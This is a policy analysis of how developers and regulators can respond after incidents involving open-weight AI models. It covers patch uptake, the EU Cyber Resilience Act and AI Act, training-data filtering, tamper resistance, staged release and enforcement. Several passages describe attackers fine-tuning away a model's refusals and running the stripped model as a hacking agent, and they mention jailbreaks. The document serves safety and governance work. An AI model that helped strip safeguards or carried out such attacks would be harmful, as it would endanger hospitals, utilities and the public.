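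People who run open models on their own servers seem to be much worse at installing fixes. Xu and colleagues studied five security flaws in Ollama and found that, depending on the flaw, between 0.43% and 2.90% of outdated servers had installed a fixed version by the end of the study. The share of servers running software older than one of the fixes nevertheless fell from 55% to 24% in seven months, mainly because old servers disappeared and new ones arrived with newer software. A developer that tracked only this share might conclude that its advisory had worked when hardly anyone had followed it.

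These percentages probably understate how well the average owner would respond. The study tracked internet addresses, so it would count a server that moved to a new address as a departure, even if the server was up to date there. It also covered only people who had left a server open, who are likely to be less careful than a hospital's technicians. Even so, the gap between 3% and the Log4j figures is too wide for a developer to assume that private users will read a notice and act on it.

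### The Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of hardware and software, has turned part of this practice into law. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the flaw or incident, and a fuller notification within 72 hours. The final report on an exploited flaw is due 14 days after a corrective measure is available, and the final report on a severe incident is due within a month. The manufacturer reports once, through a shared platform, and the national response team that receives the report passes it to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

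Two features of the Act suit products that stay in use for a long time. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a customer's complaint or a news story can trigger the reporting deadline, and the duty to report continues after the manufacturer has stopped supporting the product. Most other obligations begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then generally have to handle flaws for at least five years and take care over the components they use, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). These duties will give a company that puts an open model inside its product a stronger reason to read advisories about that model.

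It is less clear whether the Act covers published weights on their own. The Act applies to software that people install and run themselves and generally not to software that runs remotely, so it covers a downloadable assistant that contains a model but normally not a website offering the same model. Suppliers of open-source software don't have the manufacturer's duties unless they charge for the software or make money from it in certain other ways, such as using it to earn revenue from other services. A developer that gives away weights and sells a hosted version might meet that test. But the Act defines open-source software by its openly shared source code, and weights don't fit that definition neatly. The Commission published guidance in July 2026 and, according to Orrick, has indicated that later guidance may address the overlap with the AI Act.

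The Act calls an organisation a steward if it gives open-source software sustained support without being its manufacturer. According to Orrick, a company that sells one version of a program and gives another away is a steward for the free version. The *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, describes a narrower duty for stewards, limited to the extent of their involvement in development. ENISA's web page *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* includes stewards only "once applicable", so for now the reports come from manufacturers.

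### Where the comparison with software fails

Log4j had a specific flaw, and a small change to its code removed it. A model that writes good malware may have no flaw, while one that gives wrong drug doses has something like a flaw, but nobody can point to the faulty line and the error may appear only in some answers.

| | Log4j | A model that gives wrong doses | A model that writes malware |
|---|---|---|---|
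| Who gets hurt | Mostly the organisations running it | The patients of clinics that use it | Strangers |
| Whether the person running it wants a fix | Yes | Yes | Not if that person is the attacker |
| What a fix involves | A small change to the code | New weights, or a filter around the old ones | Often the loss of a skill that honest users need |
| What an advisory can recommend | Install the new version | Switch off dosage answers, then install the correction | Repair the systems that attackers are likely to target |

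Casper and colleagues use hacking as an example of a harmful ability that is closely tied to a useful one. A model that can't recognise a security flaw in a program can't help the program's owner fix it. A developer could publish a weaker model, but attackers would keep using the strong one, so the change would only hurt defenders who switched.

CVE numbers suit a tampered file or a bug in the program that runs a model, but not behaviour that appears in one answer in 100 and changes when someone fine-tunes the weights. No comparable catalogue for faulty behaviour is in general use. A developer can still give each fault its own number and use it in every notice. That would help a clinic whose supplier has renamed the model, as long as the supplier knows which model it started from.

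Coordinated disclosure is also less effective for public weights than for ordinary software, where delaying publication gives maintainers time to prepare a fix that everyone can install. The delay still gives hosts and known builders time to add filters, but any phrase that defeats the model's safeguards will keep working on old copies. The advisory should therefore omit such phrases even after a corrected version is available.

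### An accident with a medical model

In a hypothetical case, a developer learns that its model sometimes gives children's doses that are ten times too high, and that a child has died. Hosting companies run the model for 600 of the 1,000 medical products that use it, and the other 400 run it on private machines.

Nobody gains by keeping this fault secret, so the developer publishes an advisory the same day. The advisory lists the affected versions and recommends switching off dosage answers for children. The developer also writes to every host and to the 100 private users it knows of. On Tuesday it releases a filter that blocks these answers, and on Wednesday it releases a set of 300 test questions.

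By the end of the week, hosts that serve 540 of the products have installed the filter, and 80 of the 100 known private users have switched the answers off. The developer doesn't know who the other 300 private users are, so it can't write to them. If they respond no better than the owners of Ollama servers, at most 9 will act on the advisory. About 629 of the products would then be safe and 371 unsafe, including 291 that belong to these unknown users.

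More notices on the download page would do little for these users. A health regulator can write to every clinic in the country, including those that have never heard of the developer, and tell them to stop relying on AI for children's doses until their supplier confirms which model the product uses. The developer therefore makes asking for this letter its first recommendation to the AI Office, and calls the regulator without waiting for a reply. When the corrected weights are ready, the developer tells the same people and asks the hosts to keep the filter on until each customer has switched.

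### An attack on a water company

Suppose criminals remove the safeguards from an open model and run it as an agent on rented machines. The model finds a previously unknown flaw in a remote-access program that many water companies use, and the criminals use the flaw to shut down the pumps at one company. Releasing a filter or a corrected model would not help, because the criminals would not install either one.

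At 09:00 on Monday 3 May 2027, a security firm tells the model's developer and the maker of the remote-access program what it has found. The Cyber Resilience Act now requires the program's maker to report this, whichever tool the attackers used. Its early warning is due by 09:00 on Tuesday and its fuller notification by 09:00 on Thursday. The national response team passes the report to its counterparts, which tell water companies to disconnect the program or restrict who can reach it.

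The model's developer reports to the AI Office. It runs the attackers' recovered prompts on the altered model to see whether it can find similar flaws in other products from the maker of the flawed product, and sends that maker the results privately. It gives security firms the altered file's hash and examples of the code the model writes. It asks the cloud company to preserve the evidence on the rented machines and suspend them, and asks hosts to refuse uploads of the altered model.

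The maker releases a fix on Friday 14 May, so its final report is due by 28 May. Other criminals can now study the fix and build their own attack, perhaps with the same model, so a water company that waits for its monthly maintenance day is taking a serious risk. The original attackers may also have kept a copy of their model elsewhere and can use it to look for another flaw. The developer should therefore lend engineers who know the model well to the maker, so that the maker can use the model to search the rest of its code before the attackers do.

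## Reassessing the risk and changing later releases

A developer that can't recall its published weights can still change its next model. When a signatory to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* releases a model, it gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why it considers the model's systemic risks acceptable. If a serious incident shows that this explanation was wrong, the signatory has to revise it, check whether its general safety rules failed, and apply the lesson to models it hasn't released yet.

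### Updating the Model Report and the safety framework

Under Measure 7.6 of the code, signatories update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined their justification for accepting the risk. The code's examples include serious incidents and near misses involving either the signatory's own model or a similar one. If attackers use a DeepSeek model to find flaws in hospital software, a company with an equally capable open model should therefore check whether it assumed in its own report that nobody would succeed in doing this.

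Some incidents don't undermine the justification for a release, for instance because the report may already have allowed for occasional medical errors. But a developer that justified a release by the model's refusals loses that justification once a version that no longer refuses does serious harm. In the Belgian hospital example, the altered model answered all 40 of the attackers' prompts, so the company in Lyon could no longer rely on refusals in its report.

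Under Measure 7.2, signatories must also state in the report the foreseeable conditions in which their justification would no longer hold. A developer of open weights can choose conditions it can observe without logs. For example, it could commit to a new assessment if a derivative without safeguards passes 100,000 downloads, or if outside researchers remove the safeguards for less than €500.

An update requires a full new risk assessment. The code allows a "reasonable amount of time" for this, and the developer must send the result to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally. Signatories also update the reports on their most capable models every six months, unless the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (such as its access to tools) have stayed the same. Published weights don't change, but people keep building new tools for them, so a developer shouldn't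 assume this exception applies.

Under Measure 1.3, signatories review their safety framework, which contains the company's rules for assessing and reducing risk across all its models. They do this at least every 12 months, and sooner if an incident suggests that the risks of one of their models are unacceptable. They check whether the rules are adequate and whether staff followed them. If staff skipped a fine-tuning test that the framework required before release, the company needs a plan to make sure they run it next time. If the framework never required the test, the company has to change the framework.

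An incident involving one model can also affect a company's obligations for its other models. The code lets a signatory treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, which can exempt the newer model from outside evaluation. The earlier model can serve as a reference only while there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. If the earlier model loses that status, the signatory has six months to find another reference or complete the work it skipped. A company that justified several releases by comparison with the same model may have to reassess all of them.

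The code's definition of post-market monitoring may leave a gap, because monitoring ends when the model is retired "from being made available on the market". A developer that deletes its download page could argue that it no longer has to monitor the model, even though thousands of copies are still running. That argument is weak while other companies still supply the model, and the commitment on serious incidents covers the model's entire lifecycle in any case.

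### What "not proceeding" means for published weights

Under Measure 4.2, signatories proceed with a model's development, supply and use only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", add safeguards and assess it again. A host can switch a model off and repeat these steps until it passes, but a developer that has published a model's weights controls only some of its development, supply and use.

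| Activity | Can the developer stop it? |
|---|---|
| Training or releasing a new version | Yes |
| Offering the weights on its own page | Yes |
| Running the model on its own service | Yes, or it can continue with stronger filters |
| Supply through mirrors and other hosts | Only by persuading them, or by enforcing a licence that gives it the power |
| Use of private copies | No |

It makes more sense to apply the commitment to decisions the developer still makes, such as whether to keep a download page open, than to all use of the model. The code counts other people's use as use of the model, so a strict reading would commit the developer to stopping use it can't stop. But a signatory that finds the risk unacceptable can hardly leave its download page up because copies exist elsewhere.

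The new assessment may never reach an acceptable result, because the developer can't change the copies that caused the concern. The code doesn't specify what should happen then. Tse and colleagues recommend that if a released model moves into their highest risk category, "mitigation must shift to ecosystem-level responses". Those responses may reduce the harm without making the risk acceptable. In that case, the developer should state in the Model Report that the risk remains unacceptable and describe what it has done about it.

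A developer may be tempted to redefine "acceptable" risk instead. Signatories have to set their criteria in the framework and record every change to it with reasons. The AI Office could therefore see if a developer had relaxed a limit shortly after an incident.

### A higher standard for the next release

Safeguards have to achieve more before release when the remedies available afterwards are weaker. Measure 5.1 requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", including fine-tuning attacks, and to take account of how the developer will release the model. A downloaded copy may have no protection beyond the model's own refusals, so a safeguard that is adequate for a hosted model can be inadequate when the same model is released for download.

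Signatories must also leave a safety margin in case people get round or disable their safeguards. When they test those safeguards, they have to consider whether anyone has defeated them before. After an incident, the developer knows at least one method that works and would have trouble defending a new release it hadn't tested against that method.

Suppose the company in Lyon fine-tunes its next model, Alder 2, exactly as the stranger fine-tuned Alder, and the altered model answers 38 of the attackers' 40 prompts. The new refusal training does almost nothing to stop this attack, so the company should keep the weights private or change how it trains the model.

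The test should also cover stronger attacks than the previous test did. Tse and colleagues recommend judging open weights by the most that a well-resourced attacker could get out of them, and setting lower limits on dangerous capabilities than for hosted models. OpenAI ran such a test before it published gpt-oss in August 2025, fine-tuning the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. The fine-tuned model still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already hosted. Such a result can become outdated, because a better fine-tuning method may extract more from the same weights a year later.

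### Removing dangerous material from the training data

Models acquire most of their knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, and developers have found that knowledge hard to remove afterwards. They can instead filter dangerous material out of the data before training begins. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences for open weights, because nobody can reactivate a capability the model never learned.

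In the leading experiment, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch in 2025, filtering material related to biological threats out of the training data for some of them. They then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on such material. The models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood. Filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated tasks. It took less than 1% of the computing used for training, according to Casper and colleagues, but it discarded many harmless documents.

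Fine-tuning a model of this size on 300 million tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^19 operations, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token. One modern data-centre chip can do that in less than a day. Collecting that much relevant text is probably harder for most attackers, so the protection depends partly on how easy the text is to find. A state laboratory with its own archive would have less trouble than a lone amateur.

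Extra filtering also can't stop a model from using dangerous information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models could still use such information when someone supplied it in the prompt or through a search tool, so an attacker who has the right documents can get around the filtering.

Casper and colleagues report that filtering training data has worked best when developers removed material on an entire field of science or engineering, and less well for narrow scientific topics and general tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter the data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used to do it, which makes it hard to find out why one filter worked and another failed.

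Filtering is also a slow response to an incident. A developer may not discover that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to start again. If an incident occurs in March and the next model finished pretraining in February, the developer can either delay that model or rely on weaker safeguards added later in training.

### Training models to resist tampering

Developers can also train a finished model so that its safeguards are harder to remove. In one approach, they simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and adjust the weights until the attacks stop working. They aim to make removing the safeguards require about as many resources as retraining the model. According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo the safeguards of any model, so these methods can only make an attack harder.

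Unlearning methods, which try to erase knowledge from a trained model, have so far resisted fine-tuning much less reliably than filtering has. They have tended to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples broke leading unlearning methods. The researchers used different models from O'Brien's team, so the ten examples aren't directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in O'Brien's work on filtering, but the gap is very large.

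Attackers don't always have to collect harmful examples to remove a model's refusals, because they can get the model to write the examples. A defence can look more durable in tests than it is, for example if the developer tries only the attacks it trained the model to resist. A developer should therefore ask an outside team to attack the model using the team's own methods.

A newer approach confines selected capabilities to separate modules during pretraining, so the developer can leave those modules out of the published version. A company could, for example, keep a module for advanced biology on its own servers and offer it to approved laboratories. Researchers have tested the approach only at small scale.

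### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Hacking is a difficult case for filtering because the same knowledge helps attackers and defenders. In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro after removing cyberattack material from its training data. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports how several models did on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws.

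| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3, its predecessor | 33.3% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they removed only about a sixth of the 57.2 percentage points it would otherwise have gained over K3. K3.1 Pro builds on K3, so removing material from the later training could not erase knowledge K3 already had. General programming skill probably explains much of the remaining gain. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, K3.1 Pro scored 65.7%, less than a point behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

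Moonshot's results are for the model as released. Because its weights are public, it matters at least as much how many of the lost 9.5 points someone could restore by fine-tuning it on hacking material. If a few hours of training restored them all, the cuts would hinder only people who use the model unaltered.

Moonshot still had good reason to assess more than K3's refusals. TechInformed reported that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations when British and American government testers examined it. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, a separate test of how well models turn software flaws into working attacks, according to the US standards agency NIST.

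The released version of K3.1 Pro remains a powerful hacking tool. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on three simulated computer networks. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI calls it the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5, which Anthropic launched in June. Neither model completed AISI's hardest simulation.

### Delaying publication of the weights

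The code's examples of safeguards include "not making the model parameters publicly available for download initially". The developer hosts the model first, so that it can watch how people use the model and correct faults before publishing the weights.

How much this delay helps depends on its length and on what could extend it. Moonshot put K3.1 Pro on its own service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. A host may notice crude misuse in that time, but outside investigators usually need longer. For instance, CrowdStrike's findings about attacks with Claude and DeepSeek models became public about five months after the first attacks. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, though a developer can start those before the hosted launch.

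Z.AI tied the release of GLM-5.3 to results as well as time. According to Tse and colleagues, it offered the model more widely as a hosted service after security partners had tested it, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Such a condition is better than a fixed date because bad results can stop the release. After an incident, the developer could add another condition, such as requiring that an outside team try and fail to repeat the earlier attack within an agreed budget.

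Delaying the release of weights while hosting the model is more useful for revealing accidents than for detecting deliberate misuse, because careful criminals can wait for the download. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, a host that handles 3 million conversations before publishing the weights has a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, though someone still has to notice it.

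### What developers say about incidents after publication

Open-weight developers' documents contain more about what they do before release than about what they would do afterwards. The framework that Z.AI wrote with Concordia AI, one of the clearer documents, recommends that developers suspend a release "whenever a model crosses domain-specific red lines", and it cites proposals that they prepare emergency response plans. If a model crosses such a line after publication, the framework offers only the ecosystem-level responses mentioned above. These are recommendations, with no deadlines and no named person responsible.

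OpenAI warned in its model card for gpt-oss that attackers could fine-tune the published model and that the company would then be unable to add safeguards or revoke access. It relied mainly on the worst-case test before release to address this. According to Tse and colleagues, Meta acknowledges in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* the weakness of monitoring after release. Moonshot also gave a preventive reason for its cuts, saying it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models could do.

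It makes sense for a developer to concentrate on prevention, because little can be undone once a model's weights are public. But the developer also needs a plan for the steps it can take without controlling other people's copies. A useful policy would name the person who can take down the download page, state which results would stop the next release, and commit the company to a date for publishing what it learned.

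### Whether restraint helps when rivals publish

A developer may object that delaying a release or reducing its capability would achieve little. If DeepSeek V4.1-Flash is free to download and solves 85.7% of the hacking tasks, withholding a model that solves 81% barely limits attackers. Defenders would lose a useful tool, and users might move to a rival with weaker safeguards. This is the marginal-risk argument, that a developer should judge a release by the risk it adds to what people can already do. Tse and colleagues accept the principle and consider the added risk minimal when a model only repeats abilities that are already cheap and easy to get. They also note that most evaluations don't systematically compare models with such alternatives.

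The argument works poorly when every developer uses it in turn. If each release raises the expected number of successful attacks by 5% over the previous level, ten releases raise it by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), although each developer can truthfully say its own contribution was small. The baseline for comparison also changes with each release, because today's release becomes the existing alternative that developers can use to justify the next one.

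Two models with similar scores may also help attackers in different ways. K3.1 Pro scored below an already open model on Moonshot's test, yet AISI found that K3.1 Pro was the first open model to reach Claude Mythos 5's level in long simulated attacks. An attacker can try several models and keep the one that works. After an incident, the developer knows that someone chose its model despite the alternatives. They may have chosen it only for convenience, but the developer should find out why before claiming that the model made no difference.

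Some companies have written the argument into their safety frameworks. OpenAI's April 2025 framework, for example, allowed it to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The AI Office discussed such marginal-risk clauses with the code's signatories on 17 July 2026. According to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*, the office emphasised that companies should use them only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards.

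Under that position, an open-weight developer can rarely justify relaxing a rule because of rival open models, which appear every few months and so are hardly exceptional. A developer that relaxes a rule in order to publish weights also can't reverse the decision, whereas a host can restore the rule when circumstances change.

The code's wording also supports a narrow use of the argument. The code's security commitment exempts a model that is less capable than one anyone can download, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. The commitments on acceptable risk and safety measures contain no such exemption. Signatories can still consider other models when they estimate the risk, because market analysis is one of the code's suggested sources of information.

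The marginal-risk argument is more convincing for old models than for new ones. If five better models are available, deleting a two-year-old one may do more harm to its honest users than to criminals. The developer of a new model near the top of what is openly available should compare it with a fixed earlier baseline as well as with its current rivals. On Moonshot's hacking test, K3.1 Pro scored 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek V4.1-Flash but 47.7 points higher than K3, which was only a few months old.

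## What authorities can order and penalise

Until an authority steps in, the developer decides which corrective measures to take. The European Commission can ask it to do more, including withdrawing or recalling the model, and can fine it for refusing. California and New York can fine large developers for failing to report or for ignoring their own safety frameworks, but neither state's AI law lets anyone order a model off the market.

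### The EU procedure

The AI Office prefers to begin with informal talks, which the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these are not sufficient, the Commission may use its formal powers, as it explains in *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

The mildest formal power is to request information. According to the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission can ask for the documentation the Act requires and anything else it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must set a deadline and state the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer of open weights has no logs of private use, and an answer that says so plainly should count as complete. The developer would still have to supply whatever it does have, such as test results, letters from security firms and the names of companies that host the model.

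If the answers are insufficient, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or have independent experts do so. The European Commission's *Article 92* requires it to first consult the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a set of procedural rules from July 2026, lets the office demand the weights, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and as much access as the developer's own employees have. Officials can download published weights themselves, but they would need the developer's cooperation to examine unreleased versions, such as one without safety training.

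At each stage, the office can choose to hold a structured dialogue with the developer. If a provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments during a dialogue about corrective measures, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this to EU competition law, where companies can settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct. The company in Lyon that published Alder might promise to host Alder 2 for six months before releasing its weights, and to test the most popular derivatives every month. The Commission can reopen proceedings if a company breaks its commitments or if the systemic risk changes significantly. Once weights are public, a stranger's new fine-tuning method can cause such a change even if the developer does nothing.

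The strongest requests come under the European Commission's *Article 93*. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a provider to:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
- mitigate a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk in the EU
- restrict the supply of the model, withdraw it or recall it

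The first item omits Article 55, which contains the duty to report serious incidents. The Commission therefore can't use that item to demand an overdue incident report, though it can ask for the same facts under Article 91 and fine the developer for the breach. The last item contains the most severe measures but doesn't expressly require an evaluation. A recall request without an evaluation would be hard to defend as necessary and appropriate, except in an emergency.

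The Commission can also act faster under the July rules by ordering interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have broken the Act. For open weights, such an order would be most useful before release or in the first hours afterwards. A provider could challenge it on the ground that Articles 91 to 93 and 101 don't mention interim measures, and that procedural rules can't create a new power.

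### Fines

The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure applies once turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with €20 billion in turnover could be fined up to €600 million. If the company in Lyon takes in €40 million a year, its maximum is €15 million, or 37.5% of its turnover. The fixed amount is therefore large relative to the turnover of small companies that give their models away. The article contains no lower cap for withholding information or access, although Christoph mentions one of 1%.

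The Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act, answers a request inadequately, denies access to a model or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. It must consider the gravity and duration of the breach, proportionality, and any commitments the provider has made, including under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

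Before imposing a fine, the Commission sends the provider its preliminary findings and gives it at least 21 days to reply. The provider can then see the evidence, which may include logs from a victim's computers that the provider had been seeking for months. But normally only the provider's outside lawyers and experts get the unredacted documents, and they may use them only for the case. On a literal reading of that restriction, the provider couldn't use the logs to correct its next model.

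The Commission has five years from the day the conduct ended to impose a fine. Suppose a company publishes weights with inadequate safeguards in 2027 and deletes its download page in 2029. If the breach ended with the deletion, the period runs out in 2034, although copies may still be doing harm. Each formal request or invitation to a dialogue restarts the five years, but the total cannot exceed ten years, excluding time the case spends in court.

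### What it could mean to recall published weights

Article 93 refers to withdrawing or recalling a model, but the European Commission's *Article 3* defines both terms only for AI systems. Withdrawal is meant to stop further supply, and recall is meant to get a system back or end its use. A request to restrict a model's supply has a clearer legal basis, because the Act's definition of "making available on the market" expressly includes models.

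The simplest solution is to apply the Act's definitions for systems to models too, since it has no others. A developer could object that the rules for general-purpose models are different in kind. *An American's Guide to the EU AI Act* (2026) notes that legislators modelled the core of the Act on product-safety law but that the later provisions on general-purpose AI depart from it. Even if the definition of recall applies to models, it covers only those that deployers have. The Act doesn't count people who use AI for purely personal purposes as deployers, so a recall might not extend to hobbyists.

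A developer would have a poor case for treating a request to recall published weights as void for impossibility if the request is to take particular steps, because the definition of recall depends on what a measure aims to do, not on whether it succeeds. Impossibility would be a good argument against a request to ensure that no copy remains in use by a certain date. EU courts have also been strict about claims of impossibility in the related field of unlawful subsidies, where governments that fail to recover the money can plead that recovery was absolutely impossible only if they made a real attempt. And if publication made a recall request void, developers could escape the power by releasing models in the way that makes them hardest to control.

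A recall should require more than closing the download page and posting a warning, though a developer could claim that this is enough. Closing the page is a withdrawal, which Article 93 lists separately. A notice asking people to stop using the model does aim to take it out of service. But the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which covers consumer goods, requires a company to contact the affected customers it can identify and use a public notice for those it can't reach. That regulation may not apply to model weights, but it is a sensible guide to what a recall normally involves.

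The best reading is that the developer must make every reasonable effort. This fits the wording about aims, and also Article 101, because a developer that has done everything it reasonably could has not been negligent. Proportionality limits what counts as reasonable. Writing to 200 known business users costs little, while suing anonymous uploaders in 30 countries could bankrupt a small company and remove few copies. A developer with no user records and no contacts at hosting companies may have to do little more than issue a notice.

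| Step | If stopping supply and warning users is enough | If the developer must make every reasonable effort |
|---|---|---|
| Close the official download page | Required | Required |
| Post a public warning | Required | Required |
| Write to known users and hosts | Not required | Required |
| Ask sharing sites to remove copies | Not required | Required for the copies it can find |
| End licences that allow termination | Not required | Required where it would help |
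| Remove every private copy | Not required | Not required |

No court or authority appears to have decided which reading is right. It is also unsettled whether a recall extends to derivatives made by other people, and whether a developer can challenge a "request" in court before the Commission fines it for refusing. Article 94 of the *EU AI Act* gives model providers the procedural rights in the EU's market surveillance regulation, including the right to be heard. An authority must state its reasons and, unless the matter is urgent, give the developer at least ten working days to respond before acting.

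After an accident, recalling the product that contains the model may work better than recalling the weights. According to the text published by Osborne Clarke, the AI Act leaves other EU laws on product safety and consumer protection in force. If a medical device gives wrong doses because of a downloaded model, the national authority can act against the device's manufacturer, which can be identified and located and has a list of customers.

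### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). Providers of systemic-risk models also received questions about Article 55. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 September that more than 30 providers had received requests. Some requests concerned safety and others copyright and transparency. The Commission has not published a list of recipients, and according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, did not name them.

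On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly raise recall in connection with particular incidents, in this case ones involving OpenAI's agents. Regnier wasn't talking about downloaded weights, so his statement doesn't show how the Commission would apply a recall to them.

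*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed as a result. It also describes an open letter urging EU leaders to follow these requests with evaluations and, if necessary, market removal and fines. As of early December, no evaluation, Article 93 request or fine appears to have become public, and no known enforcement step has involved a privately run copy.

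Developers that have not signed the Code of Practice, including Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, may be among the first to learn how the Commission treats open weights. Christoph notes that they can expect more requests for information than signatories receive and will have to answer in more detail. But the AI Office has few staff to follow up on their answers. Christoph cites a recommendation by the non-profit Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 staff supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

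### Why California and New York differ

The state laws are mainly about disclosure. The California Legislature found that the government needed mandatory, standardised reporting from developers, and that the law should avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It wanted officials to learn of dangers in time to respond, but it gave them no new power to withdraw a model. The New York State Senate's amending bill takes the same approach.

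| | EU | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an authority seek a model's withdrawal under the AI law? | Yes, by a request backed by fines | No | No |
| Who can face a fine? | Any provider of a general-purpose model | Large frontier developers | Large frontier developers |
| What is the maximum? | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |
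| Who starts the case? | The European Commission | The attorney general | The attorney general |

Both states penalise large developers for failing to report a critical safety incident, publishing a deficient document, making false or misleading statements about risk, or failing to comply with their own safety framework, including its section on responding to incidents. A developer that promises in its framework to withdraw a model after an incident therefore gives the state something close to the power to order withdrawal. For example, if the framework commits the developer to closing the download page within 24 hours of a confirmed incident, leaving the page up for a week could cost it $1 million. A developer that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" risks much less, so the penalty also gives developers a reason to promise little.

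Frontier developers with annual revenue of $500 million or less must report critical safety incidents but face no civil penalty under these provisions if they don't. This matters for open weights because a company can train a very large model with investors' money and release the weights before it has much revenue. Other laws may still apply. California's current suit against OpenAI relies on public nuisance and unfair competition law, under which a court can order a company to stop a harmful practice. It is unclear whether a court would use these laws to make a developer take down weights.

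New York also bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details. The requirement is a little like a licence, but the bill doesn't allow the office to reject a statement because the model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, on top of any unpaid share.

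### The American withdrawal order of June 2026

The federal government has gone further than either state. In June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to take Claude Fable 5 and its more powerful Mythos model offline worldwide, three days after Fable 5's release. *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, attributes the order to a claimed jailbreak, a way of getting round the model's safeguards. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls to impose the order on 12 June, and that both models returned on 1 July. The order worked because Anthropic hosted the models or controlled who could host them. European customers also lost access, and CEPS complains that Europe had no say.

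If the models had been open-weight, a similar order could have required the developer to close its download page and its own hosted service. The government could also have tried to stop American cloud companies from offering the models, and to make GitHub and Hugging Face remove the files, since both platforms are closely tied to the United States. The order could not have reached copies on private machines or foreign sites. During the 19 days it was in force, people who already had the weights would have noticed little, and new users would have looked for a copy on another site.

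The legal basis for an order might also be weaker once the weights are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that an earlier Commerce rule on AI exports excluded models with public weights. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding that rule, so the exclusion doesn't settle what a new order could cover. But it does show that officials had seen how hard it is to control the export of something anyone can download. An order issued before publication would avoid this problem, because the weights would still be private.

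### Developers with no presence in the EU

If the provider of a systemic-risk model is based outside the EU, it must appoint a representative there, who has to answer the Commission's requests. But the representative has no more control over downloaded copies than the provider does, and may not have the money to pay a fine.

The Commission's leverage depends on how much the developer could lose in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud services there, so it has revenue to protect. A laboratory in Hangzhou that only uploads model weights could ignore a fine, and the Commission would have no obvious way to collect it in China. A formal finding against the laboratory might still matter, because European companies would hesitate to build products on its model.

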